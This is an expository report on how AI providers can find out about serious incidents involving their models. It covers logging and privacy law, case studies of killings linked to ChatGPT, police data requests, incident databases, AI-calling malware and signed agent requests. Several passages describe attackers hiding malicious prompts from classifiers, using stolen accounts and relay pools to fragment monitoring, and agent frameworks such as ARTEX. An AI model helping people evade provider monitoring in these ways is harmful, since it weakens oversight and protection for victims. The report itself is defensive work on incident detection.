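Some providers are trying to make it technically impossible for their own staff to read conversations. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory while processing it, so that the people running the server can't see it. The hardware can also produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A user's device can then withhold the key that decrypts the conversation from any other program.

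Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* combines this hardware with differential privacy. Inside the protected area, a language model reads each transcript and labels it, for example as "business meeting". The program counts the labels, limits how much any one user can contribute, adds noise and releases the totals. According to June 2026 slides from USENIX, a computing association, ε is 1 per user for finding the labels, and neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the data. If only one transcript is about an alien encounter, an example from the slides, the analyst will probably never see that label.

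If an investigator asked Google to search these transcripts for a suspicious script, the search would fail. The investigator could learn that a certain kind of request had become more common, but not who had made it. Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for users' devices, restricts access to live requests even more. According to Google, its protections are meant to ensure that only the user can access the data. The best evidence would then be on the user's own phone.

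Secure hardware doesn't have to be this restrictive. Engineers could write a program that releases a conversation when a classifier is very confident that it is dangerous, and users could check that rule before sending anything. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reveals less than that. But the rule has to exist before the conversation, so it wouldn't help with a script that turns up four months later unless the program also kept its own records and let somebody search them.

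### Legal limits in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what providers can do with logs. Three principles in its Article 5 matter most here:

- **Purpose limitation:** a provider must collect personal data for specified purposes and can't then use it in ways that are incompatible with them. If it collected chats to answer users and prevent abuse, looking for serious incidents is probably compatible. Using the same archive for advertising probably isn't.
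- **Data minimisation:** the data must be limited to what is necessary for the purpose. If hashes and times would be enough, the provider will struggle to justify keeping the full text.
- **Storage limitation:** the provider can't keep data that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. "It might be useful one day" is a weak reason for keeping everyone's chats for a year.

A provider could argue that it needs logs because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to keep track of serious incidents. But signatories to the Code of Practice are only asked to consider logs, which makes it harder to claim that this duty requires a complete archive. The argument is stronger for flagged conversations.

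The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a provider could keep Clio-style summaries long after deleting the chats if the summaries count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has drafted criteria for deciding this. As Anthropic summarises them, nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about them or infer something specific about them. The attack on Clio is a reason not to assume that summaries meet these criteria.

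Separately, the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids intercepting or storing other people's messages without their consent, unless the law authorises it. A chat with a chatbot probably falls outside this rule, because the provider's own system is the recipient. Logging what a model does inside a messaging app is riskier, because the model may be summarising messages from people who never agreed to involve an AI company.

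### When a court orders a provider to keep everything

In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted to look for evidence in ChatGPT's outputs. According to The Decoder, the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, even if they had deleted their chats, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI's chief operating officer called the order an "overreach".

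The court reasoned that even short-lived data can become critical once a lawsuit has begun, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains. The court thought it was too early to weigh that benefit against the burden, and refused OpenAI's request to reconsider.

The two sides eventually agreed to end the general duty from 26 September 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to preserve future outputs from accounts the parties had agreed on.

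A chat that somebody in Texas deleted in June 2025 could therefore have survived for months or years, while OpenAI was free to delete one from Berlin. The company's safety staff may not have been able to search the Texan's chat, because OpenAI had set those logs aside for a lawsuit. Few of those logs would help with an incident in the EU anyway.

### Should providers log more?

The best argument for more logging is that neither summaries nor classifiers reliably catch a single serious act, and an unflagged conversation may be deleted after 30 days.

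Keeping every conversation for longer would mean storing billions of private conversations for the sake of a handful. If the provider kept only the flagged ones for longer, it would still lose those that the classifiers missed. Keeping hashes of the outputs would cover some of these while intruding much less on privacy.

The first argument against more logging is that the logs contain private information. If 10% of conversations contain it, as in Anthropic's test, a thief who copies a year of logs gets about twelve times as much of it as one who copies a month. Providers could encrypt older records and require a manager's approval to open them, much as Microsoft does for flagged prompts. This would be reasonable protection against thieves and nosy employees, but not against a court, which can order a company to preserve its records and hand them over.

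Critics also worry about what providers do with the conversations they read. Futurism suggested that someone could impersonate an enemy, make violent threats to ChatGPT and get the police to raid the enemy's home. This is a serious objection to hasty police referrals but a weaker one to keeping logs, because the account records might clear the victim.

There seems to be a fairly strong case for keeping hashes and flagged conversations for longer, but only a weak one for keeping everyone's full text for a year. That judgement depends on how often the missing text would have mattered, which only providers know. They could publish how many times they looked for a record after an incident and found that they had already deleted it.

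## Police reports, court cases, news, social media and incident databases

A provider that has kept the relevant conversation still needs a reason to look for it. That reason usually comes from the police, a court, a family or a journalist.

### Five cases

On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded, slightly injuring seven people. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT*, 2025). They had found searches about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and were still examining his laptop, phone and watch. The sheriff knew of no earlier case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device (Carrier Management, 2025).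 OpenAI responded with an emailed statement.

This is about as useful as a public report can be to a provider. Within a week, the police had released the man's full name, the product he used and three topics he had asked about. A provider that kept logs for only 30 days could still have looked up most of what he asked in December.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. According to Orlando Weekly, OpenAI told reporters that it learned of the attack later that month, identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect and shared the information with the police. A provider can identify such an account with only a suspect's name, even if no news report has mentioned a chatbot.

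The public could not read the suspect's chats with ChatGPT until April 2026. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes transcripts from court documents, in which the suspect asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Anyone relying on those transcripts would have learned of the chats almost a year after OpenAI did.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. That is a reasonable argument about blame, but the model could still count as involved under the AI Act, which also covers indirect contributions. The Florida Attorney General has demanded OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, going back to March 2024.

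In the third case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the family's law firm, Edelson, the suit alleges that OpenAI's own system had flagged Adam's messages. If that is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger, but it took the lawsuit to publicly connect that record to his death.

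Parents of teenagers who had died testified to the US Senate in September. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported. A mother from Texas also testified that her son's behaviour had changed after long conversations with chatbots from another company, Character. He was living in a residential treatment facility. Nobody had died and there was no obvious crime, so a provider that followed only police reports would probably have missed his case.

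In the fourth case, the provider had the conversations about eight months before the harm. OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in June 2025, and human reviewers banned the account but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister, saying that the reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". Edelson, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to contact the police.

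After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the police, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) from MCAC, an information-sharing centre for police in Maryland. (The RCMP is Canada's federal police.) CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, notes that the shooter's name was already public by then. The wider public learned of the ban about ten days after the attack, through reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

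The name also led OpenAI to a second account, which its system for catching banned users who sign up again had missed. OpenAI had flagged the person eight months earlier but, as O'Leary acknowledges, discovered the second account only after the name became public.

O'Leary also says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for telling the police in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral, and OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. The change might prevent some attacks, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to this one. According to CIPPIC, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. It is for the courts to decide whether ChatGPT's answers helped or encouraged the shooter. Families of seven victims sued in April, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI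 execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports another 30 complaints in September, from students, teachers and a principal who were there.

The last case became public much faster. On 11 August 2026, a father in Acton, Massachusetts, called the police because a tutor couldn't get into the family's house. Two days later, his 17-year-old son pleaded not guilty to murdering his mother and brother, according to Court TV's *Teen charged with murders of mom, younger brother asked ChatGPT about killing* (2026). Prosecutors said he had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to Tsui and Riess's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*. OpenAI could have read about its product within two days of the deaths.

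### When the police ask for records

Police can also ask a provider for a suspect's records. The provider learns from the request that investigators are interested in one of its users.

Under a policy that took effect in January (OpenAI, 2026), investigators in the United States need at least a subpoena to get details such as a name or an email address from OpenAI, and a warrant or its equivalent to get conversations. They have to identify the account unambiguously and state the period their request covers. OpenAI normally tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to somebody.

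While the police prepare the paperwork, they can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI can only preserve data that still exists, so a request would come too late for the hospital that noticed the theft after 120 days.

OpenAI's Irish company provides the service to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so Polish police, for example, usually have to go through Irish legal process. The policy allows OpenAI to answer foreign police directly in some cases, and both the US and Irish companies can release data without a court order in a life-threatening emergency.

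Investigators who don't know who owns an account can try to identify it by quoting its prompts and replies. They did this in what Forbes called the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, which was meant to unmask the administrator of several child abuse sites. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared prompts and replies. The warrant quoted these, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet of data. A provider could also use such quotations to search its own stored outputs, if it still had them.

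Pfefferkorn considers this warrant reasonable because it was aimed at one person and a long, distinctive reply is unlikely to match anyone else's. Vaguer warrants are a concern because a request for everyone who looked up a certain street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

The table shows how many requests OpenAI and Anthropic reported. OpenAI's figures come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's figures come from its reports for both halves of 2025.

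| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

OpenAI's total grew elevenfold in a year and a half, but 794 requests is still very few for a service that already had about 800 million users in October 2025. The total excludes US national security requests, which companies may publish only as a range. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also sent 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, about 160 for every government request it received.

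Companies don't always hand over data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received seven requests to preserve data in that period, more than three times as many as it received for conversations.

These numbers are a poor measure of how often a model was involved in harm, because a company would count a warrant the same way whether the model contributed to the harm or its records were just useful evidence. In the case of the child abuse sites, investigators wanted ChatGPT's records because they might identify the administrator. Records from a food delivery app could have served the same purpose. In another case, the model's output was part of the alleged harm. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, and the prompts had produced about 200 pornographic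 videos of a woman who closely resembled someone the suspect knew, according to Court Watch.

Somebody at the provider therefore has to read the requests with serious incidents in mind. This may be hard because OpenAI doesn't require an ordinary request to describe the crime, although an emergency request must explain what is going on. If the legal team just finds and exports the right records for each request, the safety team might never hear about a poisoning that the legal team has effectively known about for weeks.

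Some government requests for data never reach the model's provider. Anthropic encourages governments to go directly to the business customer that holds the data. This makes sense for privacy, but if police investigate a tutoring app that runs on Claude, they may get everything they need from the app's developer, and Anthropic may not find out about the investigation.

Victims' families and their lawyers can't use the police procedure. OpenAI has a separate one for civil cases, in which it responds to valid requests as far as the law allows and notifies the user where possible (OpenAI, 2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province, which was suing the company (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A lawsuit can bring a case to a provider's attention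 long before the plaintiffs have seen the conversation.

### How the incident databases work

Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise to review incident databases. Volunteers, researchers and an international organisation run the main ones, and most of the information in them originally came from newspapers.

Wei and Heim describe the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as voluntary and crowdsourced, with the public submitting alleged incidents and the organisers filtering them and publishing the results online. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one incident number, and had numbered more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. AIAAIC has a broader scope. Its full name refers to "Incidents and Controversies" and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a provider looking for deaths and injuries would have to skip a lot of other material.

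The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the web for news reports and classify them, so nobody has to submit anything. Each entry has an AI-generated summary and a short reason for classifying the event as an incident (harm happened) or a hazard (harm could have happened).

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. This could save a provider some reading, but the tracker collects no cases of its own, so any event missing from the database will also be missing from the tracker.

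Software can record incidents quickly. OECD's *Teen Uses ChatGPT to Plan Family Murders in Massachusetts* (2026), the monitor's entry on the Acton case, has the same date as the court hearing. But it also shows what can go wrong when a language model summarises the news. CNN quoted prosecutors as speaking of "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories". The entry's title turns this into a plan for murder, and the reason given for the label treats the chats as part of the suspect's "planning process". The summary includes the word "allegedly", but it also describes prosecutors as highlighting the chatbot's "role in influencing the teen's actions".

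That difference matters to a provider because the model may have contributed nothing to two deaths if a boy asked it for a horror story about a family, but it probably did contribute if he asked how to carry out the killings and got useful answers. A provider that finds an entry like this should look up what the prosecutors said rather than copy the entry's description of the model's role into a report to the AI Office.

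Human curation doesn't guarantee new information either. The AI Incident Database's page on Tumbler Ridge reproduces OpenAI's letter to the Canadian minister. Other companies can learn from the letter, but OpenAI already knew what was in it. The letter also refers to "ChatGPT" throughout without naming a model version, although a serious incident report has to identify the model. The OECD's entry on Acton likewise names only ChatGPT. Since a chat app can switch between several models, anyone outside the company would struggle to identify the version, so the provider has to get it from its logs.

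Wei and Heim think the independent databases are a good first step but often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. They also find that companies and governments participate too little, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

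### What the databases miss, and what they count twice

Aviation researchers could estimate what share of wildlife collisions gets reported. A similar figure for AI would require an estimate of the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones.

One way to get such an estimate comes from ecology. If two databases collect incidents independently, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of the total:

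N ≈ (a × b) / m

where N is the estimated total, a and b are the sizes of the two databases, and m is the number of incidents that appear in both. Suppose one database has 300 incidents for a year, another has 200, and 120 are in both. The estimated total is 300 × 200 / 120, or 500. Together the databases contain 380 different incidents, so about 120 are missing from both.

AI incident databases aren't independent. If two databases rely on the same large newspapers, they will share more incidents and the estimated total will be too low. With 160 shared incidents instead of 120, the formula gives a total of 375, of which the databases contain 340. Coverage would appear to be about 91%, even though both databases had missed the same poisonings in places that no large newspaper covers. The MIT tracker can't serve as the second database because all of its incidents are in the first.

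All five cases above happened in the United States or Canada, in English, and most involved a public attack or a killing, which journalists had every reason to write about. A pensioner in Romania who stops taking her heart medication after talking to a chatbot is less likely to appear in these databases. Her doctor may record a heart attack, and perhaps nobody opens the app on her phone. Police reports and the press are much better at picking up violence than illness, and a database built from them will have the same weakness.

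Databases can also count one event several times. The lawsuits from the seven families, the 30 September complaints and British Columbia's own case all concern one shooting, but a program that treated each as a new incident would record dozens. Matching names doesn't always catch duplicates. In August 2025, a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. He appears as Erik Stein Soelberg in WABC's *ChatGPT believed to have played role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025) and as Stein-Erik Soelberg in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT reportedly linked to first murder*. Matching by date and place would be safer, and the provider should try both names when it looks for the account.

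### Social media

The Greenwich case is also a reason to watch social media. Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT online before the killing. The police found the bodies on 5 August, and The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the chatbot's role, later that month. In principle, somebody at OpenAI could have seen the videos earlier.

They would have had to pick them out from an enormous number of posts about ChatGPT, before there was any crime to search for. Some people post strange conversations because they find them funny or are worried about a relative, and others make them up. After the killing it would have been much easier, since a provider could search for the name reported in the news and find his accounts.

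The Grok images from last winter were easier to notice because the public posts were themselves the harm. With violence or self-harm, a post may show the conversation, but the harm may happen weeks later in private, or a relative may post about the death without having seen the conversation. Social media therefore gives better early warning of some harms than of others. There is no good count of how many false leads a provider would have to check for each real one.

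A screenshot is more likely than a newspaper article to contain the exact words of a conversation. The provider can search its stored outputs for a distinctive sentence, as OpenAI did with the quotations in the warrant. If the sentence is there, the conversation is real and the provider can identify the account. If it isn't, the screenshot may be fake, or the provider may already have deleted the log.

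### From a headline to a log search

These sources are most useful if a provider checks them in a set order, quickly enough to reach its logs before they expire. A workable routine might look like this:

1. Several times a day, software searches news sites, court filings, police announcements, incident databases and public posts. It looks for the provider's product names, and for general terms such as "chatbot" or "AI assistant", near words for death, injury, fraud or sabotage. It does this in every language in which the product has many users.
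2. The software groups reports about the same event by date, place and type of harm, and keeps the links to the originals.
3. An employee reads the best original source for each group, preferably a court document or a police statement, and asks two things: is the harm serious enough, and could the provider's model have played a part?
4. If so, the provider immediately stops the automatic deletion of any records that might be relevant.
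5. Investigators search those records for whatever the reports contain, such as a name, an email address, a quotation or a time.
6. If the search finds nothing, the provider contacts the police or the downstream provider, and repeats the search when new details come out.

The fourth step comes before the fifth because public details come out slowly. In the Florida case, the transcripts were released about a year after the shooting. If a provider had waited for quotations before saving anything, it would have lost an ordinary 30-day log about eleven months before the transcripts were released.

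For very serious attacks, a provider shouldn't wait for a report that mentions AI. It could routinely check suspects' names against its accounts, including banned ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so bans are too common to serve as warnings by themselves. But once the police name a suspect, checking whether that person was banned takes little effort. The check would miss people who used a false name or somebody else's account. It could also match the wrong person with the same name, so an investigator would need a second detail, such as a town or a date of birth, before opening any chats.

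This routine works badly when a police statement mentions only "an AI chatbot". Suppose police announce that a woman poisoned her husband with a pesticide after consulting a chatbot, but they don't name her or the chatbot. It could be ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a small company's app built on one of them, or an open-weight model running on her laptop.

A provider with 800 million users could search for people who had asked about that pesticide. If one user in 20,000 did so in the month before the death, the search would return 40,000 accounts. If network addresses place one in a thousand of those accounts in the right city, 40 are left. Nearly all of them would belong to gardeners, worried parents and crime novelists, and the right account may not be among them. The search for a street address has the same problem, but here the company would be searching people's conversations without a warrant.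 Every other provider that read the statement would have to do the same, and most of them would have no relevant conversation to find.

If the police named the product, only one company would have to search. Her name would probably narrow the 40 accounts to one. The police have good reasons for withholding names, particularly those of minors, but they could often name the product without revealing anything about the suspect. If they won't name it publicly, they could tell the companies privately. Until then, the provider can keep the logs of those 40 accounts for a few more weeks without anyone reading them, and open one only if a further detail points to it.

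## Traces in malware, software repositories and web traffic

Malicious software can show which company's model was used, even when the police mention only "an AI chatbot". A program that calls a hosted model while it runs has to contact a particular company's server and present an access key, and anyone with a copy of the program may be able to read the server's address and the key. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice suggests that providers monitor known malware and software repositories, which are sites such as GitHub and RubyGems where developers share code.

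### Searching for keys and prompts

Careless criminals often write the access key, which identifies an account, into their malware, along with the prompts it will send to the model. A provider that gets a copy of the malware can look up the account, search its logs and cancel the key so the malware can no longer use the model.

*LABScon25 Replay* (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro) describes how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for such programs. The team searched VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. It wrote search patterns for different providers' keys, which have recognisable formats; OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded marker. A search covering a year found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys.

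Most of these files were harmless and contained keys that ordinary developers had left in by mistake (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*). According to Cyber Security News, the team therefore concentrated on files with several keys, because malware may contain spare keys in case one stops working. The team also searched programs for text that looked like a prompt and used a language model to judge whether each prompt was malicious.

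Researchers found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware with a built-in connection to a language model. Its operator could use GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It relied on an outdated OpenAI interface, which suggests it was written early. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and its author may have built it as a demonstration or for security testing.

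A provider could get better results from the same search, because it can check who owns each of its keys and what each key has been used to request. It could also search its stored requests for a prompt found in a malicious file, to find other accounts that the same program had used.

Most of these traces depend on the malware contacting a model while it runs. If a criminal has a chatbot write ransomware and then copies the code into a file, the program needs no API key. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) looked at 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from model-written code to fake AI apps. Only 12 of them turned up on customer computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Those 12 belonged to five families, none of which Unit 42 describes as calling a model. A model probably helped write the largest, a ransomware family called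 FunkSec.

The computer data ends in June 2025 and covers one security company's customers, so it may understate what is happening now. It is still a good reason not to treat the number of samples on VirusTotal as a count of attacks.

### Where a key leads

Google has reported several programs that query models while running. The table draws on two editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from November 2025 and May 2026.

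| Program | What it used a model for | Where the access would lead |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asking Gemini to disguise its own code | The account behind the key in the file |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Getting commands to collect documents | Probably somebody whose access tokens the hackers stole |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for passwords and keys | Probably the victim, whose own AI tools it used |
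| PROMPTSPY | Having Gemini work out what to tap on an Android phone | The account behind the current key, which operators can change remotely |

PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and couldn't break into anything. Russian state hackers used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, the first time Google saw a program of this kind in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through the AI platform Hugging Face. Alibaba would have had no record of those requests. Hugging Face might have had one, but the account probably belonged to another victim.

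This problem is likely to grow. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Some hackers also use relay software that spreads requests across a pool of accounts. A provider that finds one of these accounts may see only some of a hacker's requests, mixed with other people's.

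Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. The prompt looks harmless out of context, so a classifier might well miss it. If Google kept Gemini's response, its logs might hold the only surviving copy of the code.

Even a genuine request doesn't show that the model contributed to the harm. Unit 42 found malware that queries GPT-3.5-Turbo for the number of milliseconds to wait before continuing, and waits two seconds if it gets no answer. Another function in the same malware requests code from the model but never runs it. Akamai investigated a program that seemed to be contacting a language model, but the web address, which resembled one for a chat model, belonged to the attackers' control server.

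### PromptLock

In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The samples had turned up on VirusTotal. They contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that would search for, copy and encrypt a victim's files.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it, under the name "Ransomware 3.0", to show that a model could carry out a complete attack. ESET learned this two days after announcing PromptLock, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the researchers had uploaded the program to VirusTotal themselves.

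ESET added a correction on 3 September, saying that the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. That is partly fair, since its analysis of the file was sound and its original announcement had noted an unfinished function. But nobody had found a victim, and many readers would reasonably have taken "AI-powered ransomware" to mean that criminals were using it. The OECD's incident monitor handled the case better than it later handled the Acton killings. Its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), states that the program had caused no actual harm.

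OpenAI's logs could not have shown whether PromptLock was a prototype or part of a real attack, because the malware ran the model locally and needed no API key. Better evidence is usually in the file and its upload history. Unit 42 found that prototypes often target private test networks, contain many debugging messages and have been uploaded only once, by a university or security researcher. Some demand a ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody can collect the money. A provider should check for these signs, and for a victim, before it treats a sample as an incident.

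### What agents leave in server records

An AI agent that attacks a website leaves traces in the web server's logs. These usually record each request's time, the network address it came from, the page requested and the "user agent", a short text that the visiting software sends to identify itself. The attacked company can have these logs even if it never recovers any malware.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) lists typical habits of attacking agents. ("Super intelligence" here means AI.) The agents make decisions quickly, change and retry failed requests at once, and use passwords soon after finding them. The alert focuses particularly on ARTEX, a free program that directs language models through a break-in. ARTEX may create accounts within seconds, number its files in sequence and put the word "artex" in its user agent.

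These traces can show that an attacker used ARTEX, but not which model it was running on, because ARTEX has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Grok and others. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' copies that analysts examined, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). It matters whose model was involved because ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

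The FBI also warns that attackers can change the user agent, and that a cloud company may reassign a network address to a harmless customer. If the victim shares the times in the server's records, an AI provider can still use them to narrow a search of its logs.

Code can also contain signs of AI use. Google found a script for bypassing two-factor authentication and concluded with high confidence that a model had helped develop it. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score for the security flaw. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. These features don't identify which other model was used, and they are easy to remove.

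The attacker's own server is a much better source. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google found such a server, which its operator had left exposed. The software on it could study a newly released security patch, write an attack on the flaw it fixed and launch that attack without human help. The server held stolen data, and a comment in Russian labelled a set of model keys "for auto-exploitation". Each provider could have used those keys to look up the account behind them.

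### Signed requests and agent identifiers

Investigators wouldn't have to rely on habits and comments if agents identified themselves. One proposal, a draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth, works like this:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, as for a C2PA manifest, and publishes the public one on its website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request, such as the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and states where to find the public key.
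3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A signature is much harder to fake than a user agent, and a copied one soon expires and doesn't work on other sites.

By late 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its web requests, the internet company Cloudflare was checking such signatures for its customers, and Amazon had a preview version of signing for agents in its cloud. Signing was voluntary, and in December 2026 the FBI was still telling organisations to look for user agents, network addresses and patterns of behaviour.

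A signature identifies the company that runs the agent, which may not be the model's provider. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. An investigator could use one to find out whom to contact after an incident. If an agent mistakenly cancelled hundreds of bookings at a hotel, the hotel could give the identifier to the company that runs the agent, which could find the session without searching everyone's conversations.

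Neither method helps much if an agent or its user withholds the identifier. Someone running ARTEX on a rented server can leave requests unsigned, and an unsigned request could equally come from a person with an ordinary browser. A site could block unsigned software, but it would first have to recognise which requests come from software, and blocking would give attackers another reason to make their agents look like people. The model's provider can't add the signature, because the requests to the victim's website come from the attacker's server.

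Signed requests are therefore much more useful for accidents than for deliberate attacks. They could also help when an outsider tricks an honest company's agent into doing harm, since the agent would probably keep signing its requests.

### What providers' own threat reports add

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on criminals and government hackers who have misused their models. Outsiders discover some of these cases first, and the companies find others through their own monitoring.

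PROMPTSPY is an example of the first kind. ESET identified the program and reported that it used Gemini to keep itself running on a phone. Google, which controls Gemini, then examined the program, found that it could do considerably more than ESET had described, and disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it. Without the sample, Google might have seen only requests to analyse a screen's layout, from a prompt written to seem harmless.

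Google's monitoring of Gemini exposed an Iranian government group known as TEMP.Zagros. The hackers posed as students to get help with malware, and their requests triggered Gemini's safety responses. They also pasted in a script containing the address of their control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign. A search of VirusTotal for model keys would probably have missed this group, because its members typed questions into Gemini and their malware didn't need to contact the model.

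The same is true of several cases in a 2025 Anthropic report, as summarised by Infosecurity Magazine. North Korean workers used Claude to invent identities and pass technical interviews for remote jobs, and a criminal used it to develop several kinds of ransomware.

Monitoring a model can also provide an early warning. Google saw one group use Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses, and shortly afterwards saw it send phishing emails to all of them. Google was unusually well placed to connect the two because it runs Gemini, a large email service and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for customers. A provider without these other services would need someone else to tell it about the emails.

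Providers choose which cases to publish, and they can't publish the ones they missed. Their threat reports are good evidence that a method can work, but not of how often it does. Many of the published cases end with the provider closing accounts and include little about who was harmed.

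## Reports from users, downstream companies and outside researchers

Providers' threat reports contain little about victims, partly because providers rarely hear from them. Victims, their relatives and the companies whose products they used often know far more about the harm than providers do. Measure 9.1 of the Code of Practice therefore commits signatories to making it easier for these groups and other outsiders to report serious incidents.

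Signatories meet this commitment by "informing such third parties of direct reporting channels, if available". A link on a help page would arguably be enough, since the measure sets no deadline for replies and doesn't specify what a form should cover. China has gone further with a 2023 regulation that, as Wei and Heim note, requires AI service providers to create channels for users to report problems.

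### From the form to the reply

The Romanian pensioner who stopped taking her heart medication might never appear in an incident database, but her daughter could find the chat and tell the company. If the app is ChatGPT, the daughter can report the chat in the app or through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, which is for potential policy violations and illegal content. On the form, she would enter a link to the content if she had one, add any helpful information and state whether she thinks the content is illegal.

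Bad advice about heart pills may not be illegal or violate a policy, and a private chat has no public link until somebody shares it. She would probably have to put the most important fact, that her mother had a heart attack, under additional information. The form described in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* is also for reporting content. The reporter describes the content and explains why it breaks the law or Mistral's rules. Mistral requires the reporter's name and email address, except for reports of child sexual abuse material, and promises not to share these details.

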